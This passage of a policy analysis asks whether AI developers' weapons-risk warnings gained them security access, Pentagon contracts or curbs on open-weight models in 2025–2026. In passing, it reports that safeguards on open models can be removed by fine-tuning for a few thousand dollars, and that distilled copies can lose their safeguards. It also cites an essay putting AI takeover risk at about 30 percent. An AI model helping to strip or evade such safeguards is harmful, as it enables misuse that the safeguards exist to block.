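One case suggests that such connections do not always help. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead CAISI. Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and joined Anthropic in December 2024, lost the job within days. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that this happened after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives the department's account that it decided to go in another direction while Burns was still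 settling in. If the Post is right, Burns's link to Anthropic disqualified him. Chris Fall, who had been a vice president at the research nonprofit MITRE, took the job instead and resigned in July, Axios reported. The center still had no permanent director in November.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The closest contact between developers and security agencies comes from a White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to build a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

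Developers can then take part voluntarily. A company may ask whether a model it is developing is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model. The company and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get early access to promote secure innovation and strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

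The order, which followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April, does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that officials became interested in stricter controls after major companies with early access to Mythos warned that it could undermine the security of critical infrastructure. Anthropic had chosen who received early access, but it was not alone in raising the alarm.

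The most important arrangement so far between the developers and the security agencies came from fear of hacking, which is a serious problem for the claim that CBRN warnings gained the developers their access. Three years of talk about pathogens may have prepared officials to believe the next warning, but this is a guess about what they were thinking, and they could also have based their judgment on what Mythos did.

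The companies' critics in the deregulatory camp also had some success. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* compares the order with a leaked draft that President Trump had declined to sign, and finds one major difference, a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30. It still considers the order a victory for officials concerned about safety and a defeat for Sacks's side, and objects that the order prepares the way for licensing. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* considers that preparation the order's main strength, because any workable system of mandatory review would need a government benchmark.

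Trump also wanted the security agencies to use more AI. In *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 8 June that a presidential directive called for deeper partnerships with AI companies and instructed agencies to protect frontier models from foreign adversaries.

### How the order worked in practice

The government began controlling releases before it had finished the voluntary framework. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued its export order against Anthropic. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes Altman calling this "bad news". The administration had approved a broad launch by 8 July, so the restriction lasted about 12 days.

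OpenAI did not treat the process as a reward. According to Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing*, the company said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default". The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that a developer is not really volunteering if it has watched the government take a competitor's models offline.

The administration completed the framework at the start of August and declined to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. A day later, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the same three companies, and Meta, had not yet seen the details. Both reports could be accurate if the companies had seen a draft but not the final text. Officials briefed companies on 4 August, including Anthropic,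 OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know which models it covered.

Public knowledge of the framework comes from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. The framework excludes open models and will probably leave out many companies with less advanced systems. While the government reviews a model, the developer must keep it in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access.

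The exclusion could help or hurt smaller firms. It spares them a review that could delay a launch by a month. But Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that some small and open-source developers fear customers will prefer models that look "government-approved". Some firms that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model.

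The draft is the critics' best evidence that developers gained a say in the rules. The order directed officials to design the framework with developers, and three of the largest developers commented on the draft, which the public could not read. But under the order, officials set the threshold, and no published account shows what the companies asked for or whether officials changed anything in response.

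Since then, control has moved toward the White House and the intelligence agencies. In October, Trump made the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, his AI czar. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of the testing center's senior officials to the White House. ABC News reports that some critics fear officials will alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry, while others expect the center to gain prominence and perhaps money. The companies may find a few White House officials easier to lobby than a technical agency, but those officials also have more power over them.

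### What early access may be worth

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, published the most developed argument about what developers gain from this arrangement. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, written after the export order of June 2026, Louise Marie Hurel argues that developers that show the government their models early may gain a "moat" (anything that makes a firm hard to compete with) and an edge in winning government contracts. Officials who have spent a month with a company's model know what it can do, and they may turn to that company for their next purchase. Hurel thinks this gives developers a reason to offer access even if they dislike the process.

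The mechanism is plausible, but Hurel gives no example of a company winning a contract because it had shown its model early. She also suggests that being named a trusted partner may be commercially valuable, but in the order that term mostly describes the organizations that receive a model early, not the developer that supplies it. A bank or software company named as a partner would get a head start on fixing its own systems. The developer benefits less directly, by helping to choose the partners. Just Security argues more broadly that companies often sign up to voluntary rules out of self-interest, so one should ask how the order strengthens industry and the White House together.

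Hurel is more concerned that, without a shared standard for access, each developer negotiates with the government alone, and the government can then shape what the company sells. A firm that officials have just labeled a security risk will find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" request. This is the reverse of the usual account of regulatory capture, because the industry yields to the government. Leicht and Phillips-Robins share part of this concern, suggesting that passing an arbitrary review may depend as much on good relations with the government as on safety.

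The events of June fit Hurel's warning better than her point about the moat. By then Anthropic had a testing agreement, the nuclear partnership, an advisory council full of former officials, and Claude running on classified networks, but the government still took Anthropic's newest models offline. Access evidently did not protect the company. It might still have helped Anthropic win contracts, but the evidence for that has to come from the contracts themselves.

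### Whether agencies could test without the companies

The companies can reply that an agency cannot examine an unreleased model unless the developer hands it over, and cannot remove the safeguards from a closed model by itself. Someone from the company will have to explain how the model works, and that person will inevitably have some influence. If officials kept their distance to avoid capture, they would know less about weapons risk and have to rely even more on what the companies published.

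This is a good defense of close contact, but it does not explain why the terms should be voluntary or secret. The European Union's AI Act gives its AI Office legal powers to demand information from developers of general-purpose models (Article 91), and to require access to the models and evaluate them (Article 92). The office can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations. The conditions under which it may act are public, and companies can contest them in court.

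In Europe, access is less straightforward in practice than in law. The EU's code of practice for AI models asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining it, and RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator. Developers seem more comfortable with a testing body that cannot fine them. That was part of the appeal of CAISI, which belongs to the US Commerce Department, at least until another part of the department restricted Anthropic's models.

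A government has to keep some details of its tests secret, because publishing the exact questions would help a developer train its model to pass and might help an attacker. But it could still publish who must take the test, who runs it and how a company can appeal. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, wants that oversight done where people can see and question it, according to Nolan.

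A law requiring developers to hand over their models for testing would address the danger about as well as the present arrangement. It would also give developers less bargaining power, because they could not ask for influence in exchange for access they were required to give. Amodei asked the Senate for compulsory testing in 2023. That was an odd request if Anthropic wanted a privileged relationship with security agencies based on voluntary cooperation, unless it expected to help write the tests.

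## Defense contracts

Critics also say that presenting AI as a weapons threat helped AI companies win defense contracts by convincing officials that the models were powerful enough to be worth buying.

### What the 2025 awards were worth

In June 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed an agreement with OpenAI to develop prototype AI tools for combat and office work. It signed similar agreements with Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI on 14 July. The Pentagon could spend up to $200 million under each agreement. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* points out that the companies would get the full $800 million only if the CDAO exercised all its options, which it had not promised to do.

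The Pentagon actually committed about a hundredth of that. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists $1,999,998 as obligated, or legally committed, to each of that day's three recipients. One of them is AIQ Phase LLC, apparently the name under which xAI signed. OpenAI had started with the same amount. By 31 March 2026, the Pentagon had extended OpenAI's agreement by a year and raised its potential value by one dollar, but HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal record, shows that the total obligated to OpenAI was still $2.0 million.

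These figures may be too low. Public databases can omit classified work, and the Pentagon later added items to the agreements and redacted the descriptions. The figures are also commitments, not payments.

Even the full $200 million ceiling was small compared with the companies' other income. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) put it at 2 percent of OpenAI's annual recurring revenue, then $10 billion. The $2 million commitment was 0.02 percent of that revenue. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Channelchek's *Anthropic Files for IPO as Revenue Surges to $16.3 Billion*. At the 2026 rate, Anthropic took in $2 million about every half hour and $200 million in a little over two days. Google's parent company has annual revenue in the hundreds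 of billions of dollars. The award probably mattered more to xAI, which was two years old.

### Agreements for classified networks

Anthropic had the strongest position in classified work until early 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reports that the military and other security agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later called it a mistake that the department had been "solely reliant on one model".

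That position collapsed in February, when Anthropic refused a follow-up agreement that lacked limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The same month, the Pentagon made deals with xAI and OpenAI for classified systems. On 1 May it announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the startup Reflection. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the department had disclosed almost nothing about the terms except that they allowed all "lawful operational use".

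The Pentagon also runs GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified work that it planned to open to more than three million people. Google's Gemini was the first model on it, in December 2025. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026, but the dispute kept Claude out (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). On 10 September, Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved from Anthropic to other suppliers.

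Some newer work is close to combat. OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February lets the company place engineers with combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US military operations. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reported that SpaceX and xAI had entered a contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. The Pentagon has not published the value of the classified agreements, so they could be worth far more than the 2025 awards.

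### Warning or capability

When the CDAO (2025) announced the awards, it said it wanted the companies' "technology and talent". It mentioned their work on AI risks once, in half a sentence.

The contracts give the critics more support. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages that the site obtained through a lawsuit. All four companies were to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", and the contracts describe frontier developers as having "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft". The Pentagon was therefore paying partly for expertise in what might go wrong. But the contracts were mainly for building tools, and this was one item in them. The passages The Intercept quotes do not mention pathogens or chemical weapons. The Pentagon also used the same language for xAI, which had said far less about such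 weapons than Anthropic.

If warning about CBRN risk helped companies win defense contracts, the companies that warned most should have won the most. The table compares six developers, and its ratings of how much each stressed CBRN risk are rough judgments.

| Company | Stress on CBRN risk | Open weights | Defense work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Heavy, in testimony and company policy | None | 2025 award; classified work, mostly lost in 2026 |
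| OpenAI | Considerable, mainly in its safety framework | Some, since 2025; leading models closed | 2025 award; classified networks; GenAI.mil |
| Google | Moderate, mainly in its safety framework | Gemma models; Gemini closed | 2025 award; classified networks; GenAI.mil |
| xAI | Little in public | Some older Grok models | 2025 award; classified networks; GenAI.mil; drone contest |
| Meta | Little in public | Llama models | Llama offered to US security agencies from 2024; military headsets with the weapons maker Anduril |
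| Mistral (France) | Little | Many models | Partnership with the German defense company Helsing; agreement with the French armed forces ministry |

The four American award winners got the same contract ceiling and the same initial $2 million, regardless of how much they had warned about AI as a weapon. According to *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025), xAI had most recently been in the news before its award because its chatbot praised Hitler. Meta and Mistral found military partners while publishing the kind of models that would seem reckless in light of Anthropic's warnings. Companies evidently did not need to warn about weapons to get defense work, and Anthropic's warnings did not help it keep the defense work it had.

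Capability is a better explanation, since the four winners made most of the leading American models. Michael also compares suppliers on performance. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), he says that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. Michael had an incentive to say that the switch was going well. Another official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, but blamed GenAI.mil's missing features rather than its models.

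But capability doesn't fully explain the Pentagon's choice of suppliers. Reflection had not released any models when the Pentagon chose it for classified networks, and Warren asked whether Donald Trump Jr. had been in contact with officials about the award. She had earlier asked whether Musk's time in government had helped xAI. Her questions are not evidence of favoritism, but a buyer who looked only at performance might not have chosen Reflection or dropped Anthropic. By 2026, a supplier's willingness to accept the Pentagon's terms seems to have mattered at least as much as the quality of its model.

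The table could also miss an effect that helped every company equally. Anthropic's warnings may have persuaded officials that AI in general was powerful and led them to buy it from every company. But the Pentagon's early interest can be explained without warnings about weapons. According to Breaking Defense, officials were attracted by the models' ability to summarize large numbers of documents, help staff follow confusing regulations and draft purchasing paperwork. After ChatGPT appeared, the Pentagon set up Task Force Lima in mid-2023 to study whether such models were reliable and useful. In late 2024 most of the military's work with them still consisted of small projects and tests, according to Fortune (2024).

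Anthropic's early lead in classified work is better evidence for the critics. Goodwin, relying on Anthropic's website, says the company was among the first to put its models on classified government networks and to deploy them at the National Laboratories. In July 2025, Anthropic said its first federal deployments, in national security, had begun more than a year earlier. That is roughly when the National Nuclear Security Administration started testing Claude for nuclear risks. Concern about weapons may therefore have brought Claude into secure settings before its competitors, and officials who became familiar with it there may have found other uses for it. The dates are consistent with this explanation, but no published document shows that the nuclear testing led to the military work. If it did, the advantage Anthropic gained lasted less than two years.

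### Safety language and military standards

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI developers' talk of safety helps the military adopt systems that would fail ordinary safety standards. Both work at the AI Now Institute, and Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer who once worked at OpenAI.

Their argument begins with nuclear power. Society decides how much risk it will tolerate, and engineers then have to show that a plant stays within that limit. On one common scale, for example, a safety system at the strictest level may fail no more than about once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered this kind of analysis, thought that in a democracy technologists should measure the risk and leave the decision about how much is acceptable to the political process.

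No such limits exist for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that developers have set their own instead, and have used a supposed arms race with China and speculative "existential" risks to justify fast adoption. They also accuse developers of borrowing engineering terms without keeping their meaning. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. AI developers apply the term to broad, unquantified claims, such as that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe". A military official who recognizes the term may then approve a model that nobody has tested for the job it will do. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a particular aircraft design under specific requirements, not vehicles in general.

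The technical part of this argument is persuasive. Testing whether a model can help someone grow anthrax does not show whether it can tell a barracks from a school, so a company could be right about bioweapons and still sell the Pentagon a model unfit for choosing targets.

It is less clear that developers' language caused the military to lower its standards. Some later events fit the argument. Three months after the paper appeared, the Pentagon hired four developers to forecast risks from their own kind of product. Khlaaf told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. She also said, in an interview republished by the AI Now Institute, that proper testing usually takes much longer than the four contracts allowed. But she also pointed to the Pentagon's decision to cut its own operational testing office in half. Officials lowered standards themselves by making that cut, and it is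 hard to see why they would have needed developers' language to do so.

Not all officials believed the developers. Task Force Lima studied the technology for almost 18 months and approved it with extensive precautions, and the Marine Corps told its staff to "distrust and verify all outputs". By 2026 the Pentagon was pushing developers to remove limits. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a draft and that it rejected the language. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the final contract, then withdrew the statement. Either way, the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions than a developer had built in, which suggests that it was not letting developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

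Khlaaf and Myers West quote Vice President JD Vance, who said in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. They argue that developers made such contempt possible by detaching the word "safety" from reliability. Their theory is hard to test because it attributes both trust in developers' safety claims and scorn for those claims to the developers themselves. Their argument is also mostly about existential risk and the framing of AI development as a race. They regard misuse by outsiders, the subject of the CBRN warnings, as an old problem that is separate from whether a system is safe to use. Even if they are right, they have not shown that warnings about bioweapons helped developers sell anything to the Pentagon.

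### Value beyond the contracts

The companies clearly expected more from government work than the initial $2 million. OpenAI and xAI used their awards to launch new government businesses. In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to the whole federal government for $1 for a year, according to Washington Technology's *GSA and Anthropic ink deal for Claude AI across all government branches* (2025). A month later xAI offered Grok for 42 cents per agency, according to the government's purchasing agency, the GSA (2025). A company that charges so little presumably hopes for later sales or the prestige of having the government as a customer.

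That prestige might be valuable if, for example, a bank reasons that a model the Pentagon trusts with secrets is safe enough for the bank's own data. The best evidence for this is what Anthropic said it could lose without the government's approval. In court filings in March 2026, its executives said that the government's blacklisting of the company could cut that year's revenue by several billion dollars and damage its reputation, as Babu and Thomas reported for Reuters. The lost revenue would be many times the most that the 2025 agreement could have paid. But Anthropic was asking a court for help, so it had a strong reason to stress the harm. Some of the expected loss may also have come from defense contractors having to stop using Claude, rather than from lost prestige.

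Anthropic's results show little sign of the feared damage. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026, just before the break with the Pentagon, according to Fortune (2026). By June its valuation was close to $1 trillion, Fortune reported after the government had acted against the company a second time. Its revenue for the first half of the year was nearly fourteen times that of a year earlier. Anthropic might have grown even faster with the Pentagon's support. Still, if business customers had cared much about that support, losing it should have slowed sales noticeably.

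A reputation for taking weapons risk seriously could attract cautious businesses even without a defense contract, but Anthropic's sales figures don't show whether customers chose Claude for that reputation or for the model's quality.

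## The weapons argument against open weights

A weapons warning could matter most in the part of the critics' case that concerns open weights. A company would struggle to explain why nobody should be allowed to give a model away unless it could point to a very large danger, and such a restriction would remove a competitor. By contrast, a company can sell software to the Pentagon without mentioning biological weapons.

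### The argument, premise by premise

Most versions of the argument rest on four premises:

1. Nobody can recall a model's weights once its developer has published them.
2. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.
3. A capable enough model would give real uplift, meaning more help than other available tools give, to someone trying to make a weapon of mass destruction.
4. The expected harm from that uplift would outweigh the benefits of publishing the model.

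If all four are true, developers should not publish models above some level of capability.

Few people dispute the technical claims about recall and safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that scan conversations for dangerous content, and a person who runs the model on their own computers can leave them out. Others are refusals the developer trained into the model, which further training can remove. In July 2026 NIST (2026) assessed GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. The model seemed to resist trick prompts better than other Chinese open models, but NIST pointed out that people who host an open model themselves can get around its safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the cost of stripping the safeguards from a later Zhipu model at a few thousand dollars of computing. *Beyond the binary*, a report by the European think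 tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), cites research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it for harmless purposes.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, an opinion article in Tech Policy Press, objects that closed models can also lose their safeguards through fine-tuning or copying. That is true, but a company that hosts its own model has some chance of noticing this and can close the user's account.

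Whether a model gives real uplift is also a factual question, but a much harder one. The machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately well-funded state program develop weapons of mass destruction. Deciding whether that uncertainty justifies withholding a model requires a judgment about who should bear the burden of proof.

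The fourth premise is entirely a judgment, as an unusually frank forum essay shows. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, estimates that publishing models able to give amateurs significant help with bioweapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Most of that comes from a small chance of a very large disaster. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and the essay supposes that such open models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires an increase closer to one in 300, or deaths from other kinds of attack. The estimate is hard to check because, even if it is right, most years will pass without an attack.

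The essay advises people who worry most about AI escaping human control not to campaign against open-weight releases. Its author puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 percent and thinks open models reduce it by letting outside researchers study powerful systems and making the public more aware of what AI can do. One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones, and the author agreed that the benefit was quite uncertain. The essay doesn't recommend releasing the models either. But it shows that someone can accept the first three premises, expect a horrifying number of deaths, and still reject the conclusion. A reader who thinks an AI takeover is far-fetched would not share the essay's main reason for tolerating those deaths.

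### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow. Suppose a would-be poisoner with textbooks and a search engine has a 1 percent chance of succeeding. If a new open model would raise that chance to 3 percent, its marginal risk is 2 percentage points. If somebody has already published an equally good model, the new release adds almost no risk, although the poisoner's chance is still about 3 percent.

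Marginal risk is a sensible test for a company deciding whether to publish one model, but it works less well as a policy for all developers. If ten developers in turn each publish a model slightly better than the last, they can all truthfully report a small marginal risk even if the total increase is large. Zhang also notes that people assessing marginal risk need a common baseline and often can't establish one.

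OpenAI faced this question when it published gpt-oss, its first open language model since GPT-2, on 5 August 2025. It had delayed the release for further safety work. Before publishing the model, its researchers trained a copy to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology, as an attacker might, and judged that even this copy fell short of the level that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats as high risk.

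According to Zhang, the bigger version of gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models on a test of practical laboratory know-how and troubleshooting. The best models on that test, open and closed, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of human experts' scores. But DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, did about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss could still add some biological capability.

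These results look alarming when gpt-oss is compared with human experts, but the comparison with R1 makes it unclear what OpenAI could have prevented by withholding the model. OpenAI's decision to release it is evidence against the charge that the company used fear of weapons to suppress open models in general. The evidence is weak, though, because OpenAI kept its best models closed and launched GPT-5 as a closed model two days later.

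### What closed developers would gain

Open models limit what closed developers can charge, and the limit falls as the gap in quality narrows. Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking ability longer, at six to seven months in October. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in April and found it about eight months behind the American frontier overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

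Customers may care less about those tests than about whether a model does their work. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that the model had tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a popular ranking of text models, at prices well below those of premium American models. British and American government testers found it significantly weaker than frontier models at hacking (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). So an open model can threaten a company's sales before it matches the most dangerous abilities of that company's models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that models such as Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic's annualized revenue to more than $65 billion.

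The same revenue figure shows that cheap competition had not yet done Anthropic much visible harm. But a company can want protection from a competitor that hasn't hurt it yet, and Anthropic and OpenAI would both gain if capable open models disappeared.

They could also gain from a rule milder than a ban. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes how the Trump administration came to accept the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 over long negotiations, in which Anthropic demonstrated the classifiers that make the model refuse dangerous requests. Leicht points out that this kind of assurance will never work for an open model, because users can train such guardrails out. A safety test that applies to every new model and takes safeguards into account could therefore give different results for a closed model and an open model with identical abilities. In 2023 Amodei proposed compulsory tests without proposing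 to ban open models, but for the most capable open models the tests might have had much the same effect as a ban.

In July 2026, the Mozilla executive Raffi Krikorian told Axios that the heads of American AI companies would have little reason to lobby against open models unless they saw those models as a serious competitive threat. His argument holds only if they don't believe their own warnings, which is the point in dispute.

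Some defenders of open models also have commercial interests. Nvidia defends open models and sells chips to the people who run them. In December 2026, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open models, citing lower costs among the benefits (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### What the companies asked for

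OpenAI made its best-known proposal about Chinese models in March 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan. The company called DeepSeek "state-controlled" and compared it with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker. It suggested that the United States and its closest partners ban Chinese equipment and Chinese models that violate users' privacy or create security risks. After press reports described this as a call to ban DeepSeek, OpenAI said it did not want to stop people from using such models, but wanted foreign data centers to avoid risky Chinese technology in return for access to American chips.

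Whichever reading is right, OpenAI based its proposal on the Chinese government's power to demand data from DeepSeek or make it tamper with its models, not on weapons. OpenAI also mentioned that DeepSeek's models were more likely to give harmful instructions, but its examples were identity fraud and intellectual property theft.

Anthropic came closer to making the weapons argument. In February 2025 Amodei reported that DeepSeek's R1 was worse at withholding information about bioweapons than any other model the company had tested, though he did not think R1 was dangerous yet. But he mainly wanted tighter chip export controls, and in July 2026 he said he did not support banning open models.

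Some lobbying may have gone beyond these public positions. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) quotes Sacks as writing that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". In the same article, an unnamed source close to the administration says leading labs "or their allies" bring officials an idea for banning open models every three to five months. If this account is accurate, it is the most direct evidence for the critics' charge. But it comes from a single source on one side of an internal fight, who named no company and did not say what reasons the labs gave. The "allies" could also be think tanks that no lab had asked to lobby.

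In 2026 the companies' public campaign was mostly about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies that distill a competitor's models, often through false accounts. Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of doing this, and in July it urged tighter export controls, arguing that Chinese rivals were closing the gap by copying, according to Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) describes a joint warning in September from the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which named six Chinese companies and warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation.

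The distillation complaint does have a link to weapons. Just Security explains that a copied model may keep much of the original's ability while losing its safeguards. If the copier then publishes the weights, people seeking chemical or biological weapons could use them. That danger is plausible, but copying would also cost Anthropic money, so the company would have reason to complain even if Claude couldn't help anyone make these weapons.

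*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes the defenses against copying that Anthropic announced in October without waiting for a law. The company restricted users' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation, built a system to detect bulk copying, and banned tens of thousands of accounts. It reported that these steps had reduced the amount of Claude's reasoning that copiers could extract by 90 to 99 percent, but had also lost it some revenue and inconvenienced honest customers.

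These defenses seem to have partly worked. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported in November that blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic, together with new American limits on the use of overseas data centers, were delaying Chinese flagship models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)). American closed developers therefore gained time against open competitors in 2026 through their own engineering and American chip rules, while no government had restricted the publication of weights.

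Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urges Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a House bill, and wants the government to sanction the Chinese labs involved. She argues that a longer American lead would allow more time to develop AI safely. Amodei made a similar argument to the Senate in 2023.

### Weapons and China call for different remedies

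People often make the weapons argument and the China argument together, partly because most of the best open models are Chinese, but the two arguments cover different models. The weapons argument applies to any sufficiently capable open model, including one from Meta, Mistral or OpenAI. The China argument applies only to Chinese models, open or closed, so it gives no reason to restrict American ones.

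The two worries also call for different policies. Keeping a model out of banks and government offices is a reasonable response to the worry that Beijing could tamper with it or make American companies dependent on it, but it would not stop a terrorist in another country from downloading the same model. Replacing Kimi with an equally capable open model from California would not help with that either, because the terrorist could download the replacement.

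The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese open models in November 2026, and it mostly makes the China argument. Its five headline findings cover how widely American companies use the models, how cheap they are, how much their development relied on copying, how Beijing uses them to create dependence, and the risks from their growing abilities and hidden behavior. None of the five mentions biological weapons. The foreword warns about misuse, but its example is hacking. It says Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks at about the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

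Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarizes the recommendations, which include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and launching an initiative to build American open-weight models. No one who fully accepted the weapons argument would recommend such an initiative without a limit on capability.

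A policy aimed only at Chinese models would help Anthropic and OpenAI, but it would also help Nvidia, Meta and Reflection, which published its first open model in October 2026. A policy based on weapons would hurt those last three companies. Closed developers would therefore gain most from a weapons policy, but officials were mainly considering one aimed at Chinese models.

### What governments did

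The US government formally examined the weapons argument in a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. President Biden had asked the NTIA to study models with widely available weights. The report used marginal risk as its standard and concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government gather evidence, watch for signs of growing risk and prepare to act. Zhang notes that governments have accepted that withholding weights is among the strongest safeguards available but have not set out clear steps for deciding when to require it. Two months after the report, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that open-model developers had opposed.

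In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, the first American export control on model weights. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, about twice the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time. The officials who wrote it cited weapons of mass destruction among their concerns. Yet the rule exempted any model whose developer had published the weights, as well as closed models less powerful than the best open one. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that exemptions made the rule largely symbolic.

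The only federal rule on model weights that was based partly on fear of weapons applied to closed developers and exempted open ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. More than a year later, Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* described the rule's licensing requirement as unenforced.

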